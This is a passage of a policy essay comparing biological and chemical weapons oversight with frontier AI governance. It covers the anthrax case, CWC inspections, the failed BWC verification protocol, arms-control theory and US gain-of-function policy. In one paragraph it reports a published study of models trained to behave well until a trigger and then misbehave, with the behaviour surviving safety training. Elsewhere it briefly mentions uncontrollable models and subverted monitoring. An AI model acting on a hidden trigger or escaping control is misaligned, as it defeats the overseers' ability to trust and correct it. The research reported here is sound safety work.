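A year later, a National Academies panel that had reviewed the FBI's science at the bureau's request found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask as the source. But it said the match was weaker than the FBI had claimed, and that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The panel did not assess the rest of the evidence. Ivins therefore remains a strong suspect, but nobody has proved his guilt.

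If the FBI was right, the attack came from a laboratory whose purpose was defensive, and the institute's honesty about that purpose did not prevent it. Tucker had warned in 2004, before investigators settled on Ivins, that a trusted insider was a greater risk than a burglar. By then the attack had helped increase the number of insiders. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in 2001 to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005, and thousands of academic scientists had begun working on dangerous germs.

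### Telling defence from attack

Britain anticipated the problem. In 1968 it circulated a paper that proposed opening suspicious research to international investigation, and its 1969 draft treaty would have banned research aimed at producing germ weapons. The American and Soviet negotiators dropped the word "research" from the text, so the BWC does not define where permitted study ends.

In 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, then head of the army's biodefence institute, tried to explain to Congress how defensive research differs from weapons work. He said that early research for a vaccine looks much like early research for a weapon, but that a vaccine maker then tries to weaken the germ, while a weapon maker tries to strengthen it, grow it in bulk and find a way to spread it. Leitenberg notes that, by this standard, parts of the later American programme counted as weapons work.

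Intelligence agencies have used checklists to tell weapons plants from legitimate ones, including an American list from 1993 with about forty features. An AI company would look legitimate on some of them, since it has private funding and products for sale, but suspicious on others, such as high pay, an elite workforce and spending that exceeds output. Surface features like these are a poor guide to an organisation's purpose. People arguing about biodefence have relied more on five broader criteria: intent, quantity, means of delivery, secrecy and outside review.

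Most experts have named intent as the deciding test of whether research is defensive or offensive, and it is the hardest test to apply. Leitenberg concluded in 1970 that people judge a piece of research largely by what they already believe about the country doing it, and he admitted that this made the test circular. A later dispute supports his conclusion. Alibek said that a Soviet institute's genetic engineering project was preparation for a weapon, while the institute said it was vaccine research. Leitenberg found that an American army scientist had used a closely related method to develop vaccines.

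Outsiders have the same trouble judging an AI company that says it builds powerful models in order to make them safe. They can't see its motives, and its staff may sincerely believe a story that also suits its investors. But good intentions remove less of the danger in AI than in biology. A scientist who wants only a vaccine has no reason to build a bomb, so most of the remaining danger comes from accidents and theft. An AI company with the best motives might still release a model that helps a poisoner, or build one it cannot control.

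Leitenberg thinks that the Soviet Union and Iraq showed their programmes were offensive by building factories able to make germs by the ton. Small amounts reveal little about whether a programme is offensive or defensive. The Pentagon has said that it sets no numerical limit on the germs it holds for defence, though the amounts are generally small.

The quantity test fails for AI, where the nearest equivalent to quantity is compute. A company would need a huge amount of compute to build either the best commercial product or a weapon. A regulator may be able to use compute to decide which models to examine, but not to tell what they are for. A dangerous model also doesn't need to be stockpiled, since a single file of weights is enough.

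**Means of delivery.** One suggested dividing line is the point at which researchers combine a germ, or a harmless substitute, with a device for spreading it. Even this line has proved open to dispute, since the CIA's lawyers approved a replica bomb. It is still the clearest of the five, because a bomb has few peaceful uses.

Frontier AI has no such moment. A company delivers its model through an app or a paid connection for other businesses, and students, hospitals and criminals all use the same connection. The company's business is selling that access, whereas a vaccine maker has no need to sell bombs. The comparison with weapons laboratories therefore does not fit most AI companies, which openly sell a general tool rather than make a weapon. It would fit better if a company built a system specifically to choose military targets or break into computer networks. An inspector could then ask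 what the system was designed to do, as Enemark does with the bomb.

The secrecy criterion applies much better to AI. Leitenberg reports that people with long experience of biodefence in Britain, the United States, Sweden and Russia considered openness the key to removing suspicion. Leonard, too, thought that work on germs or weapons could be justified if scientists and the public could examine it. But openness does not always remove suspicion. When the State Department accused China in 2005 of keeping a weapons capability, it cited studies that Chinese military scientists had published in open journals.

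Anyone with a subscription can test a released AI model for hours, whereas no foreigner could inspect Compound 19. But the public does not see the training data for leading commercial models, the models a company uses only internally, or most of its failed safety tests. Some safety research resembles Project Jefferson because it creates a small version of a danger to study it. In January 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that they had trained models to behave well until a particular signal appeared and then to misbehave, and that standard safety training had not removed this behaviour. Unlike the Jefferson researchers, they published the result, so other scientists could criticise it.

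Secrecy can also have a good reason. American officials opposed declaring their biodefence sites because they feared revealing the country's weaknesses to enemies. AI companies can likewise say that publishing a model's weights would let anyone remove its safeguards. As a compromise, Tucker proposed declaring every biodefence project, including the classified ones, and withholding only the technical details that would help an attacker. An AI company could tell a regulator about each internal model and each dangerous test on similar terms.

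The American projects had little outside review. Most of their lawyers worked for the agencies that wanted the projects to go ahead. The White House learned of Clear Vision only after it had started, and the Pentagon never told the White House about Bacchus. A former senior official conceded to Miller and colleagues that somebody should have been responsible for checking all such work against the country's treaty commitments. AI companies have a similar weakness when their own staff decide whether a model is safe enough to sell. Outside evaluators test some models before release, but usually at the company's invitation and on terms it has agreed to.

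Reviewers need expertise as well as independence. In 2001 a German campaign group, the Sunshine Project, accused German army scientists of offensive work because they held bacteria carrying antibiotic-resistance genes. A Swedish laboratory had added the genes as a routine research tool. UN inspectors in Iraq had the opposite problem at Al-Hakam, a guarded desert weapons plant that Iraq said made animal feed. They first visited in 1991 and were still arguing among themselves about it three years later. They built their case from many small contradictions between Iraq's explanations and what they could see and calculate. AI evaluators who can only question a finished model have less to go on than those inspectors had. To check a company's account of its work, they would also need its internal records and staff who were free to talk.

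Insiders can harm a company's safety efforts or expose its failures. An employee who steals a model's weights could put the model beyond the company's control, much as a scientist could walk out with a vial. Background checks reduce this risk but don't remove it. But insiders also revealed Biopreparat, after satellites and diplomacy had failed to. One of them, Pasechnik, had to leave his country to tell what he knew. California's SB 53 legally protects some employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, though it mainly covers people whose jobs involve managing such risks.

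## Why chemical weapons got inspectors and biological weapons did not, 1993–2026

Since the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997, its inspectors have visited army depots and civilian factories. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) spent much of the 1990s drafting a similar system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and members have not agreed on one since. Both kinds of weapon can be made in civilian plants, so dual use alone can't explain the difference.

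### From declaration to inspection

Under the general purpose criterion, a company may make phosgene for plastics, but an army may not put it in a shell. The treaty lists certain chemicals in three schedules to identify which factories deserve attention. A chemical on none of these schedules is still illegal as a weapon.

| Group | Example | A site must declare yearly amounts above | Inspectors may visit above |
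|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 grams | Any declared site |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

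Each government collects these figures from its companies and sends them to the OPCW in The Hague once a year. The OPCW chooses sites to inspect, partly at random. It gives 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days for the less dangerous categories. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. If they take a sample, they can set their analyser to recognise only the chemicals relevant to the treaty. This lets a company show that it makes no nerve agent without revealing its recipes. Before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year.

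The treaty also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The accused government can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. But the accused government may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and limit the analysis of samples, a compromise known as managed access.

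No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection. Governments may fear that a search would find nothing and embarrass the accuser, or that the accused would demand one in return. Since none has been requested, it is hard to tell whether the threat of an inspection deters cheating or whether potential cheats have stopped taking it seriously.

The destruction of stockpiles is easier to measure. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent, most of it Russian or American. Inspectors checked the stocks and watched the plants destroy them. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last munitions in Kentucky in July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of 2012 by years, mainly because burning or neutralising old shells safely was slow and expensive. The 72,000-tonne total covers only what governments declared, because inspectors cannot count hidden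 weapons.

### What the chemical companies got

The chemical industry could have blocked the treaty, since inspectors would spend much of their time in its plants. Instead, trade associations in the United States, Europe and elsewhere helped write the rules. In 1989 the Australian government brought together officials and companies from more than 60 countries in Canberra, where industry representatives promised to support a ban. Companies also opened plants for trial inspections, which showed negotiators what inspectors could usefully see.

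Companies had several reasons to help. Western firms had sold Iraq materials that went into its poison gas, and the industry wanted to distance itself from weapons. It also expected some kind of inspection and preferred rules it had shaped. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. The treaty's trade rules later gave firms another reason to support it, because members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American industry warned that staying out could cost it $600 million a year in exports.

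Armed forces were just as protective of their secrets. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections that no government could refuse. The Soviet Union had always resisted foreign inspectors, so the offer carried little risk until it accepted the principle in 1987. American defence and intelligence officials then began to worry about what Soviet inspectors might see, and by 1991 the United States was asking for more control over access. The US law that implements the CWC lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the treaty does not allow.

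### Syria and Novichok

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which were shipped out of the country by the middle of 2014. But OPCW specialists found traces of agents that Syria had not declared, and its government repeatedly changed its account. Investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. Using chlorine as a weapon broke the treaty, but Syria had never had to declare it, because chlorine is too widely used in water treatment to be on the treaty's schedules.

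In 2017 Russia protected Syria by vetoing a UN Security Council resolution to extend the joint UN and OPCW investigation into chemical attacks there. Russia had no veto among the CWC's members, who can decide matters by a two-thirds vote when they cannot reach consensus. In 2018 they voted to let the OPCW itself name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it would need to check more than a hundred sites, several times the number Assad had declared.

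In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. Novichoks were not on the CWC's schedules at the time. In November 2019 the treaty's members added several groups of them to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the treaty began.

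The new list soon proved incomplete. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that the OPCW reported was not among the chemicals added. It was still an illegal weapon because of its purpose, but no company or government would have had to declare it under Schedule 1.

These cases show that the inspection system was built to find arsenals large enough for an army, which require tonnes of agent as well as raw materials, storage and trained troops. No threshold in the schedules would reveal the bottle of agent an assassin needs. Inspections are partly effective against a government that lies. OPCW inspectors did not stop Assad from keeping part of his arsenal, but they documented contradictions in his account within months. BWC members have no comparable way to test a declaration.

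### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991 BWC members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether the treaty could be verified. The experts studied 21 possible measures, from reading scientific journals and satellite images to sampling and permanent monitoring at a site. They reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough, but that combining some of them could make it easier to tell a weapons programme from peaceful work.

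In 1994 members created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding addition to the treaty, called a protocol. The group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a full draft in 2001. Under it, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and their vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made short visits to some of these sites, and members could have asked it to investigate suspected violations. The visits would have been less intrusive than CWC inspections, partly because American negotiators had insisted on protecting drug companies and biodefence sites.

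The American negotiator Donald Mahley told the group in July 2001 that his government could not support the draft, even with changes. He said it would neither make the treaty easier to verify nor deter a determined cheat, and would put biodefence secrets and confidential business information at risk. He also worried that it would weaken controls on exports of equipment useful for making weapons. Many allies had been ready to accept the draft because they thought imperfect visits were better than none.

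At the time, the United States was running or planning the secret projects that the press revealed that September. A duty to declare biodefence work would have forced it to disclose them or break the new rules. The projects may not have decided the matter, because officials had other reasons to dislike the draft and the Bush administration distrusted many treaties, but they make the concern about secrets easier to believe.

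The other members did not continue without the United States. The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, which gives every country a veto. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on BWC meetings, argues in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) that without this rule the group could have carried on, as several delegates wanted. A protocol without the United States would have left out the country with the largest biotechnology industry but still put inspectors into other countries' plants.

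### What an inspector must see, and must not

Mahley's two main objections seem to conflict, since he called the visits both too weak and too revealing. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a theory in which both can be true. In it, one government might arm in secret while a rival watches. The watcher must be able to see enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement). But inspections may also reveal information that would help the watcher in an arms race or a war. They must not reveal so much that the watcher would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

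The government that might arm will keep its promise only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

In this inequality, τ is the chance that the watcher detects a secret programme in a given period, λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in that period, and k is the programme's cost. W is what a party that cheats could expect from a conflict once armed, and V is what it would get if caught. S is the total value the agreement saves the two parties, and δ, a number below one, makes future gains count for less than present ones. The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the reward for complying multiplied by the chance that cheating forfeits it, because a secret programme comes to light when the watcher detects it or when it succeeds.

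The faster a secret programme is likely to succeed, the more likely the watcher must be to detect it. In an invented example where δ is 0.9, S is 2, W − V is 4 and k is 0.1, a programme with a 10 percent chance of success in each period requires only about a 5 percent chance of detection. If the chance of success rises to 30 percent and nothing else changes, the required chance of detection rises to about 35 percent.

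If satellites and spies can reach that level, the two governments can agree without inspections. Otherwise the watcher has to go inside, and a second condition applies:

1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)N] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A is what the inspecting government could expect from a conflict after seeing what inspections reveal, and N is what the other government would get if it shut out inspectors and tried to arm but had not yet succeeded. The left side is the total the two could gain by openly breaking the agreement, and the right side is the full value of what they are disputing. The first condition sets a minimum level of openness, and the second sets a maximum because A rises as inspectors see more. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

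Chemical weapons seem to meet both conditions. An arsenal requires tonnes of material and a visible supply chain, so even a limited inspection greatly improves the chance of detection. Most of the plants belong to civilian companies that hold few military secrets, and managed access and the restricted analyser protect much of their other confidential information.

Inspections for biological weapons need more access than those for chemical weapons, and that access also puts more at risk. A cheat can destroy a stock of germs before a visit and regrow it afterwards, so an inspector would need frequent and intrusive access to have the same chance of finding it. But visits to biodefence laboratories could expose a country's weaknesses. In a drug factory, the production strain may itself be the trade secret, and a thief can grow more of it from a single swab. Mahley was saying, in effect, that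 the visits in the draft were too limited to detect cheating reliably and already too intrusive to accept.

The same inequality fits the American decision to accept the BWC without inspections. Officials who saw little to gain from cheating in effect treated W − V as small, so even poor intelligence seemed good enough. But the inequality depends on what the potential cheat believes, and Soviet leaders valued germ weapons more than the Americans did.

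Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on other cases, including Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Saddam Hussein blocked the most intrusive inspections even after he had ended his weapons programmes in the mid-1990s, because he believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was still hiding weapons. Full access might have shown that he had ended the programmes and still led to his overthrow.

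The theory is less convincing for biological weapons. It assumes that an observer may miss cheating but never mistakes innocent work for cheating. In biology such mistakes are a large part of the problem, as the dispute over the German army's antibiotic-resistant bacteria showed. How much inspection a state can safely accept is also a matter of opinion. Britain, Germany and Switzerland had valuable drug companies too, yet they would accept the visits that Washington called too dangerous. A government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always say that inspectors would see too much.

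### Telling the factories apart

Vaynman and Volpe trace the problem to two properties of the technology itself. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, based on its physical features, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it. The second is how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, which depends on how many uses it has and how cheap it is. Inspections are needed when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but they become dangerous when the technology has many uses, because an inspector who came to look at one thing will see much else.

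With each feature graded high or low, the theory makes four predictions:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Limited agreements, with little inspection: warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements possible, with intrusive inspection: nuclear fuel, chemical weapons | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 |

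An agreement fails when a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe checked this against 24 military technologies. Among the five in this dead zone, they found only one notable arms control treaty, the BWC, which they consider flawed because nobody can verify it. They put biotechnology before 1953 in the same group as chemical weapons, since biology then had fewer uses. They argue that the Geneva Protocol fits this group because it covered only use in war, which an enemy would almost certainly notice.

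Chemical weapons fit the theory in one respect. Inspectors have to go inside plants because one that makes ink can also supply mustard gas. Their visits reveal little about an army's other forces because armies use the gas for so few tasks. But the chemical industry supplies nearly every other industry. Vaynman and Volpe consider this mix of few military uses and many commercial ones unusual, and link it to chemical companies' demands for protection.

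The same article also describes biological weapons this way, as agents for specialised units, with "peaceful cousins" everywhere in the economy. If both weapons have few military uses and huge civilian industries beside them, integration can't by itself explain why only one treaty has inspectors. The article also counts the BWC as evidence for its theory because the treaty works badly. That is reasonable, but it means that neither a missing treaty nor a weak one could count against the prediction.

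A better explanation adds quantity and timing to the theories. Negotiators could set a threshold of 30 tonnes for phosgene because a few kilograms are too little to fight a war with, whereas no threshold would separate a biological arsenal from a freezer of samples. The CWC's negotiators finished as the Cold War ended, a few years after Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers, and the superpowers had already agreed to destroy most of their own stocks. The biological weapons protocol reached its final stage just after a sceptical US administration took office. If Tóth had finished a year or two earlier, the protocol might have been signed, though perhaps the US Senate would not have ratified it.

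### The working group since 2022

The deadlock among BWC members lasted two decades. They exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories, but nobody checked these, and many governments sent none. In 2022 Russia became the first member to complain formally to the Security Council under Article VI, accusing the United States of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. Most countries thought the charge baseless, but the BWC had no neutral inspectors who could have settled the matter.

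In December 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification as one of its seven topics. They gave it 60 days of meetings over four years and, according to CBW Events, encouraged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The group did not finish by then, and when its December 2025 session closed, it had agreed on about half of its draft report. The annual meeting of members opened three days later and could not adopt its programme of work or rules of procedure, according to a draft report published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Russia had been blocking the rules for years over the role of observers.

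The talks went better in 2026. By the end of a session in February, members had agreed, formally or informally, on about 75 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). They still disagreed about whether all verification measures must be legally binding or some could be voluntary. By the end of August the figure had reached 93.5 percent, Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

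That figure is provisional, because members have agreed to each paragraph only on condition that they agree to the whole, so one refusal could undo all of it. At the August session some delegations would not confirm paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks a few weeks earlier. The hardest questions left included trade sanctions, the powers of the annual meeting, and whether the new bodies must work by consensus. Iran and Russia had raised the most objections in recent sessions, but the United States also held out on several points. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

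The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a full review conference will follow in 2027. If members adopt the draft report, it would create one body to advise on science, another to help poorer countries with peaceful biology, and a further group to discuss verification, but it would not give them inspectors. The verification group would take up roughly the same question that VEREX began with 35 years earlier.

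### Could AI do the inspecting?

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) urged governments to spend less time on the details of the proposal and use the political opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) was more sceptical and pointed out that Trump had spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance.

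The most plausible use of AI is to sift more evidence than human analysts can read. A system could compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and flag contradictions. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes how drug manufacturers already use AI to spot unusual readings in their plants, and how similar software could check a laboratory's inventories against its door and equipment logs. But the paper calls using AI to detect weapons programmes or verify the BWC largely untested, and reports that nobody had yet used it even for the treaty's routine reporting.

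In Coe and Vaynman's terms, AI might raise τ without giving more foreigners access, which would ease the conflict between transparency and security. The gain would be largest for evidence that a government can't easily control, such as trade data from other countries. A laboratory's own records are less useful, because a government with a secret programme could keep that work out of them. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, adds that someone could alter the algorithms to subvert the monitoring. A system that "everyone can trust" would therefore need data and software that rival governments could examine, but some of the best data would come from spies.

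False alarms would be a bigger difficulty. If ten of the world's 10,000 biological sites hid weapons work, and an AI system caught nine of them while wrongly flagging one innocent site in a hundred, it would flag about 109 sites, 100 of them innocent. Real accuracy would probably be lower, because developers have only a few known weapons programmes to train the system on. Someone would then have to visit the flagged sites to tell them apart, and BWC members have failed to agree on visits since the 1990s.

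The United States had not brought a worked-out system to the negotiations by the following summer. Guthrie's daily accounts of the August 2026 session describe American delegates questioning the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification and mention no American plan for AI.

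## Rules for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, 1975–2026

The weapons treaties leave each country to regulate peaceful experiments, including those that make a germ deadlier or more contagious. In the United States, scientists wrote the first rules for risky work, and the agency that paid for much of the research enforced them. Since 2011 the government has suspended, loosened and rewritten its rules several times, most recently in July 2026.

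### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory staff and spread. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards. Researchers appear to have observed the moratorium.

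About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the research. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, turned this advice into guidelines that applied to institutions it funded.

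Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, went further. Its city council halted the riskier experiments for some months, and in 1977 it made the federal guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA research in the city, regardless of who funded it. Elsewhere, private companies mostly followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Asilomar, often cited as proof that scientists can govern themselves, took place under unusually favourable conditions. The field was small, most of its members lived on public grants, and hardly anyone had a product to sell, so they lost only months and some pride by waiting. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. The danger turned out to be much smaller than people had feared, so NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years, and nobody knows whether the precautions would have contained a serious one.

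In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, also held a conference at Asilomar, where AI researchers and others produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. One principle was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. No funding agency was prepared to make the principles conditions of funding, as NIH had done for biology, and within a few years many of the people they were meant for were competing to sell the same kind of product.

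### The ferret experiments

The phrase "gain of function" entered policy debates in 2011 because of two NIH-funded projects on H5N1 bird flu, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin wanted to know whether that could change. Each made a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

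Supporters thought the results proved that the threat was real and showed which changes health officials should look for in wild viruses. Critics replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, in which case the experiments had created a hazard for little benefit. In December 2011 the government's biosecurity advisers asked the two journals to leave out the details. Flu researchers then voluntarily paused this kind of work. The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the advisers reversed their recommendation, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 on Fouchier's, and the journals published both in full.

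By then the debate was shifting from the risk that terrorists would misuse published research to the risk that pathogens would escape from laboratories. In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox also turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause affected about twenty projects, though NIH later let roughly half of them resume.

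*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, from U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of NIH, describes an informal committee of NIH scientists that gave guidance on which experiments the pause covered. NIH let coronavirus experiments in Wuhan go ahead because it judged that the pause did not cover them. Some of the hybrid viruses made there later proved more harmful to mice that carried human genes, and critics accused officials who denied having funded gain-of-function research of giving false testimony. Much of this dispute is about whether a rule should depend on the results an experimenter expects or the results that occur.

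### How likely is an accident?

In 2014 the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby tried to put a number on the danger of making a contagious and deadly flu virus. They multiplied three things:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance that a worker catches the virus × chance that the infection spreads worldwide × deaths in the pandemic

For the first, they used records from American high-security laboratories, which had four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent a year. Outbreak models gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would set off worldwide spread. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance each year that a given laboratory would start a pandemic. Pandemic flu tends to infect between a quarter and somewhat more than a third of humanity. If it killed 1 percent of those people, about 20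 million would die. If it killed 60 percent, the rate among confirmed H5N1 cases, well over a billion would die. They estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

An expected death toll is an average, and in nearly every year the actual toll would be zero. But if ten laboratories each worked for ten years at the higher rate, the chance of at least one pandemic would be nearly 10 percent.

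Fouchier replied in 2015 that the average laboratory was the wrong comparison. None of the infections in those records involved a virus. His staff worked with sealed cabinets and respirators, had been vaccinated against H5N1, and would quarantine and take antiviral drugs after any exposure. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution and concluded that his laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. Even if every such outbreak became a pandemic that killed a billion people, the expected toll would be about 0.03 deaths a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is more than 60,000 times higher.

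The gap comes mostly from two choices. Lipsitch and Inglesby judged the work by the record of many laboratories, and Fouchier judged it by the design of one. He also multiplied his precautions together, which is right only if they fail independently. A worker who hides an exposure defeats the drugs and the quarantine at once, and a mislabelled sample can reach people who have no idea what they are handling, much as the contaminated flu sample did in 2014. (He had a better point about severity, since the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it.)

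The historical record also counts against the estimate of 33 billion years. SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing outbreak killed one researcher's mother. The flu strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from the 1950s, and most specialists suspect a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident. None of this happened in Fouchier's laboratory, but rules have to cover other laboratories too. The higher estimate is also uncertain because its rate of 0.2 percent is based on only four infections. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.05 percent or more than 0.4 percent. In a study of about a thousand pages commissioned by NIH, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific mostly compared experiments with one another, because the data on human error were too poor to support absolute odds.

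Nobody can do even this much for AI. The first term in the formula requires a count of accidents and a measure of time at risk. A year of flu work in 2014 was much like one in 2004, but each new frontier model can do things that earlier ones couldn't, so a harmless record with old models is poor evidence about the next. There is also no agreed unit of exposure, which could be a training run, a month of public use, or a copy of the model working inside the company. New reporting duties in Europe and California may eventually provide a count of serious incidents, but not a stable measure of exposure to divide it by.

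The later terms are no easier to estimate for AI. Epidemiologists can estimate how far a virus will spread from the number of people each patient infects. There is no comparable constant for an AI system outside its developer's control, because its spread would depend on the chips it could reach, how well other people defended theirs, and its own abilities. Past pandemics also give a range of death tolls, but there is no series of AI catastrophes that could provide one. Experts' probabilities of disaster from AI are overall judgements, not products of measured rates. Even with measured rates and a shared formula, the two sides of the flu dispute reached estimates that differed by a factor of at least 10,000.

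### From the 2017 framework to the executive order

In December 2017 the US government ended the funding pause and set up a health department review of proposals likely to create an enhanced pathogen that was both highly contagious and highly deadly. The policy exempted vaccine development and the tracking of natural outbreaks. By 2023 the department had reviewed only a handful of projects, partly because the funding agency decided which ones to send.

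A broader policy followed in May 2024. It combined the review of research on possible pandemic pathogens with older dual-use research rules, which applied to a list of agents, and it made universities responsible for more of the initial screening. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement within 120 days and told agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research.

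Two days after the order, NIH issued *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), refusing new applications for such work. It followed this in June with the notice *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025). By late July, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) had written to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations to protest at the suspension of dozens of grants, some for research "long recognized as essential to public health". The replacement policy took more than fourteen months.

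### The policy of July 2026

White House OSTP's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), written by the president's science office, forbids federal funding for research on a biological agent that could have significant negative consequences for society and that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent's harmful effects worse;
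2. weakening immunity to it, or the vaccines against it;
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The first outcome includes mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier rules relied on a limited list of germs, whereas this policy starts from an experiment's possible results. The word "achieves" also addresses the Wuhan dispute, since an unexpected result now counts.

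In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. It is the first ban to use that term, but NIH's 1976 guidelines had already barred several kinds of experiment, including some that would have given disease-causing microbes resistance to useful drugs.

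Research that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes can still receive funding. The lead scientist must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into this class. If it does, the scientist and an institutional review committee with at least five expert members assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to avoid the forbidden outcomes. A single federal review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days.

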